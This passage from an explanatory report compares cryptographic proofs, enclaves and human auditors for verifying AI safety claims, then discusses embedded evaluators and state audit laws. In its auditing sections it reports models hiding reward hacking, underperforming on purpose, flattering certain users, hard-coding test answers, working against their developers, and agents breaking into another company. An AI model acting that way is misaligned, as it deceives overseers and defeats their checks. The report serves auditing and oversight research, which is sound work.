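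Checks between rival companies are the hardest case. Suppose two developers agree to check each other's deception claims before a release, but neither will share its weights or take the other's word. If the developer making the claim hosts the enclave, it could forge the counts, and if the rival hosts it, the weights are at risk. They would need a neutral host, and the secrecy of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars would still depend on the security of that host's building. With a proof, the weights never leave the developer's premises. Rivals should therefore use proofs, and turn to an enclave only if the prompts are too sensitive to show to the other side.

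The public can't run the model and has no particular reason to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. An attestation is quick to check and better than a bare assertion, especially if the host is independent and the report is in a public log. But a developer who wants strangers to believe the two counts should prove them. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestation as the efficient alternative to "prohibitive" zero-knowledge proofs, which was fair when a proof took minutes per token but no longer holds for an audit that costs $32.

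### Using several methods together

A proof about the integer surrogate needs a safety margin that the proof can't establish. An enclave can measure that margin by running the original and the surrogate on the 2,000 prompts, then sign the largest difference. Schnabl and colleagues use a similar step, in which an enclave makes the compressed model and signs a statement that it came from the original. If someone later breaks the enclave, the reader can no longer trust the margin, but the proven counts for the surrogate still hold.

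The methods also combine the other way round, with an enclave for every run and proofs for a random sample. Suppose the enclave publishes a signed yes or no for each prompt, and a public random draw then picks 100 of the 1,000 honest prompts, whose answers the developer must prove. If the developer forged 30 of those 1,000 answers, the sample would include at least one forgery about 96% of the time. The proofs would cost a twentieth as much as proving everything. For this audit, that saves about $30 at most, which isn't worth the complexity. It could be worthwhile for longer texts or tests with many steering directions.

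The case for combining enclaves with proofs is strongest for the service itself. Proving every reply in the earlier example would take thousands of GPUs, while running the model takes 115 to 150. If enclaves slow the model by 7%, they add about 10 GPUs, and proving one request in 10,000 adds one more. The enclaves would cover every reply, and the proofs would deter the provider from forging signatures with a stolen key, since even a small random sample would probably expose repeated fraud. The provider would still need a proof system that tolerates the rounding in the floating-point arithmetic behind its ordinary replies.

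Anchuri and colleagues add a dispute protocol that would suit two parties who both hold the weights, such as a developer and a regulator. If their results differ, they compare their committed activations halfway through the calculation, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For 43 layers, six comparisons find the first layer where they disagree. A referee then needs to recompute only that layer, and could use the same method to narrow the dispute to a single multiplication.

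## What does a human auditor do that a proof cannot?

The methods compared so far all check a claim that somebody has already written down. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it invites outside assessors partly because they help validate its safety claims and "protect against blind spots". A proof can do part of the validation, but finding a blind spot takes someone who notices a problem the developer never mentioned.

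### Finding a behaviour that nobody has named

In an *auditing game*, researchers hide a behaviour in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in 2025 with four teams. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high training score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and they had trained the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In another game, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

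People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the single model with 56. They implanted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the copy not to confess. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right.

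With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best prompting tools. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified that behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features pointed to AI governance, though three other tools did better.

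Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Its active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent auditing the model still asked generic questions about puzzles. A proof that the feature values were correct would not have helped the agent.

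Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Its developer could validly prove that it criticised at least 900 of 1,000 flawed essays, but the proof would not reveal this bias if none of the essays came from someone claiming to work at Anthropic. The agent found the behaviour with a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, a technique from Marks and colleagues. The invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different labs. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

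Auditors also miss a lot. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22%, even though the agent knew there was something to find, which real auditors don't know. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that behaviours researchers implant with brief extra training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge on their own.

### Exploring through proofs

Garg and colleagues argue that auditors can explore through proofs too, using their framework for proofs of training. In a summary of the work, co-author Guru Vamsi Policharla writes that the framework can "emulate white-box access", because auditors can specify the questions they want answered without seeing the model or the data. Once the developer has committed to both, an auditor can ask for follow-up proofs, for example that the dataset contains a particular record. They have built the framework only for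 logistic regression.

For a language model, the auditor could send a short program such as "run these 50 prompts and return the ten features at layer 43 with the highest average value". The developer runs it and returns the answer with a proof. The auditor reads the answer before writing the next program, so the queries have to run one after another.

The table estimates the work for 300 queries at Sable's speed on one GPU. The small query uses 50 prompts, as Sheshadri and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder tool did, and the large one uses the 2,000 prompts of the worked audit. Each prompt has 1,024 tokens.

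| Prompts per query | Time to prove one query | Time to prove 300 | Cost of 300 | Time to run 300 without proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 to 19 minutes | 1.6 to 4 days | $100 to $240 | 30 minutes |
| 2,000 | 5 to 13 hours | 2 to 5 months | $3,900 to $9,600 | 20 hours |

Like the earlier estimates, these figures exclude the work of hiding the weights and ranking the whole dictionary. Using more GPUs would shorten the wait without changing the total cost much. With 40 GPUs, a query on 2,000 prompts would take 8 to 19 minutes. Further questions about the same prompts and layer would need little new proving.

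The auditor doesn't have to wait for the proofs. The developer can sign each answer as soon as it has run the program, then prove the whole batch overnight. It should prove every answer, including those that never appear in the auditor's report. Otherwise it could falsely answer that no feature stands out on some set of prompts, leading the auditor to drop a promising line of enquiry.

Programming would probably cost more than the GPUs. Suppose one query in ten needs a calculation that no existing circuit covers, and a specialist takes two days to write and check each new circuit. That adds 60 working days to the audit.

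Exploration through proofs also restricts what the auditor can see. The auditor can ask only about data the developer has committed to, and must write programs for an architecture the developer may want to keep secret. The answers must stay small, since many detailed ones could reveal the weights. A program returns only what its author thought to request, so the auditor may miss oddities they would have noticed by reading transcripts freely. The developer also sees every query, and so learns what the auditor suspects.

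Much of the evidence is outside the model. The evaluation group METR proposes that embedded researchers investigate incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged a behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews are useful because employees "tell you what you're missing".

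### Deciding what the evidence amounts to

An auditor also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. In November 2026, the safety research organisation Apollo Research agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that the team will assess, all about *subversion*, meaning a model covertly working against its developer. The table's other two columns apply the earlier analysis of provable claims to them.

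| Claim | What a proof could show | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | The rewards given to training episodes that a committed classifier flagged | Whether the classifier recognises subversion, and whether the records are complete |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The model's scores on a list of tests | Whether the tests are strong |
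| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | The number of flagged transcripts in a committed log | Whether the log is complete, and what each flagged transcript means |
| OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion | How often a monitor catches planted examples | Whether the planted examples resemble the real thing |

Another assessor, Transluce, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. A proof could show that OpenAI reported the test scores correctly, but it could not show that OpenAI had forgotten to test something.

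The running claim needs the same kind of decision. Somebody has to choose the pass marks of 920 and 30 and decide whether a 3% false-alarm rate matters. That rate may be harmless if researchers use feature j to pick transcripts for a closer look, but unacceptable if a company uses the feature to block customers.

Human judgement takes time, and outside investigators get little time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to analyse that they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Proofs would not have saved them much of this work, because the hard part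 was understanding what OpenAI's agents had done.

### Who signs, and who pays for a mistake

A reader has to believe that someone answers for the conclusion (item 6 on the list). Illinois has written this into law for the largest developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each year, these developers must hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026).

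A cryptographic proof would not satisfy the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the Senate passed.

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to implement them.
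- The report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The auditor also checks whether the developer followed its own published framework. An interpretability finding matters only if the framework relies on it, for example if the developer promises to use a probe to monitor its models for deception.

A proof could still be useful evidence in such an audit. The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, so a developer might argue that a proof makes access to the weights unnecessary. That argument would be weak if the auditor wanted to explore the model. The bill also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A developer could attach a proof to such a summary, although the bill doesn't mention proofs.

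The developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a company's revenue. The bill sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, though other laws may.

The bill also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This provision is the most relevant to misleading interpretability claims, and a proof could help either side in a dispute. If a missing equation in the circuit allowed a false count to pass verification, the developer could cite the accepted proof as a sign of good faith. If the count was true but the developer had picked easy prompts,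 the proof would tie the claim to those exact prompts, making the selection easier to demonstrate in court.

Starting in 2029, California's AB 1405 will require anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state (text reproduced by CalMatters, 2026). A covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. Ramos, a journalist, reports that a companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent audits.

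An AI auditor under AB 1405 is a person, partnership or corporation, so a proof cannot be one. The auditor must use "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment" and sign the report. The report must also describe what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. A proof contains no such list, so readers have to work out for themselves what the proved statement leaves out.

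The law also requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, and a proof would fit this requirement well. A later investigator could use a stored proof to recheck a count without the weights, which is hard to do with an auditor's notes. The investigator would still have to keep a working verifier for that long.

The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including systems they designed for the company they audit. A firm that wrote the circuit for a developer's proof therefore probably couldn't audit a finding that depends on that circuit. Few people can write or read these circuits, so this rule could make qualified auditors scarce.

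An auditor that violates AB 1405 can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general, so it has something to lose by signing carelessly. With a proof alone, only the developer, or perhaps whoever wrote or reviewed the circuit, can be held responsible.

### What the companies promised

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including watching training and talking to staff, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access". Later that month the two companies and four others signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. None of these promises is legally binding. A proof wouldn't fulfil any of them, because they all involve letting people from outside into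 the companies.

So far, the access has been narrower than the September wording. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. They cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx, and some can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy to hide things.

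Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. The Illinois bill forbids an audit if either side has a financial interest in the other, which may or may not cover such a partnership. California's rule also excludes business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Policharla's summary lists payment by the audited company among the main weaknesses of third-party auditing, so Garg and colleagues would see this arrangement as a reason to prefer proofs.

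AI labs and evaluators have also argued about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic disputes that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI denies seeking approval rights over whole reports. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the labs consider crucial intellectual property.

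An evaluator and a developer could use zero-knowledge proofs together to help with this problem. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo finds that a monitor missed 40 of 200 planted examples of subversion, and OpenAI asks it to remove the examples and the monitor's details. Readers would then have to trust Apollo for the figure. If OpenAI proved the count for the committed monitor and examples, Apollo could publish the proof with its own explanation of why the result matters. The contract would have to require OpenAI to make the proof, because only OpenAI holds the secret data.

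Of the four, Goodfire's work is the closest to interpretability claims. It will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some findings. Its independence is open to question. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and reports that OpenAI considered buying it. If Goodfire published the running claim about an OpenAI model, a proof would let readers accept the two counts without judging Goodfire's motives. They would still have to trust that Goodfire had looked for a second deception feature and would report one if it found it.
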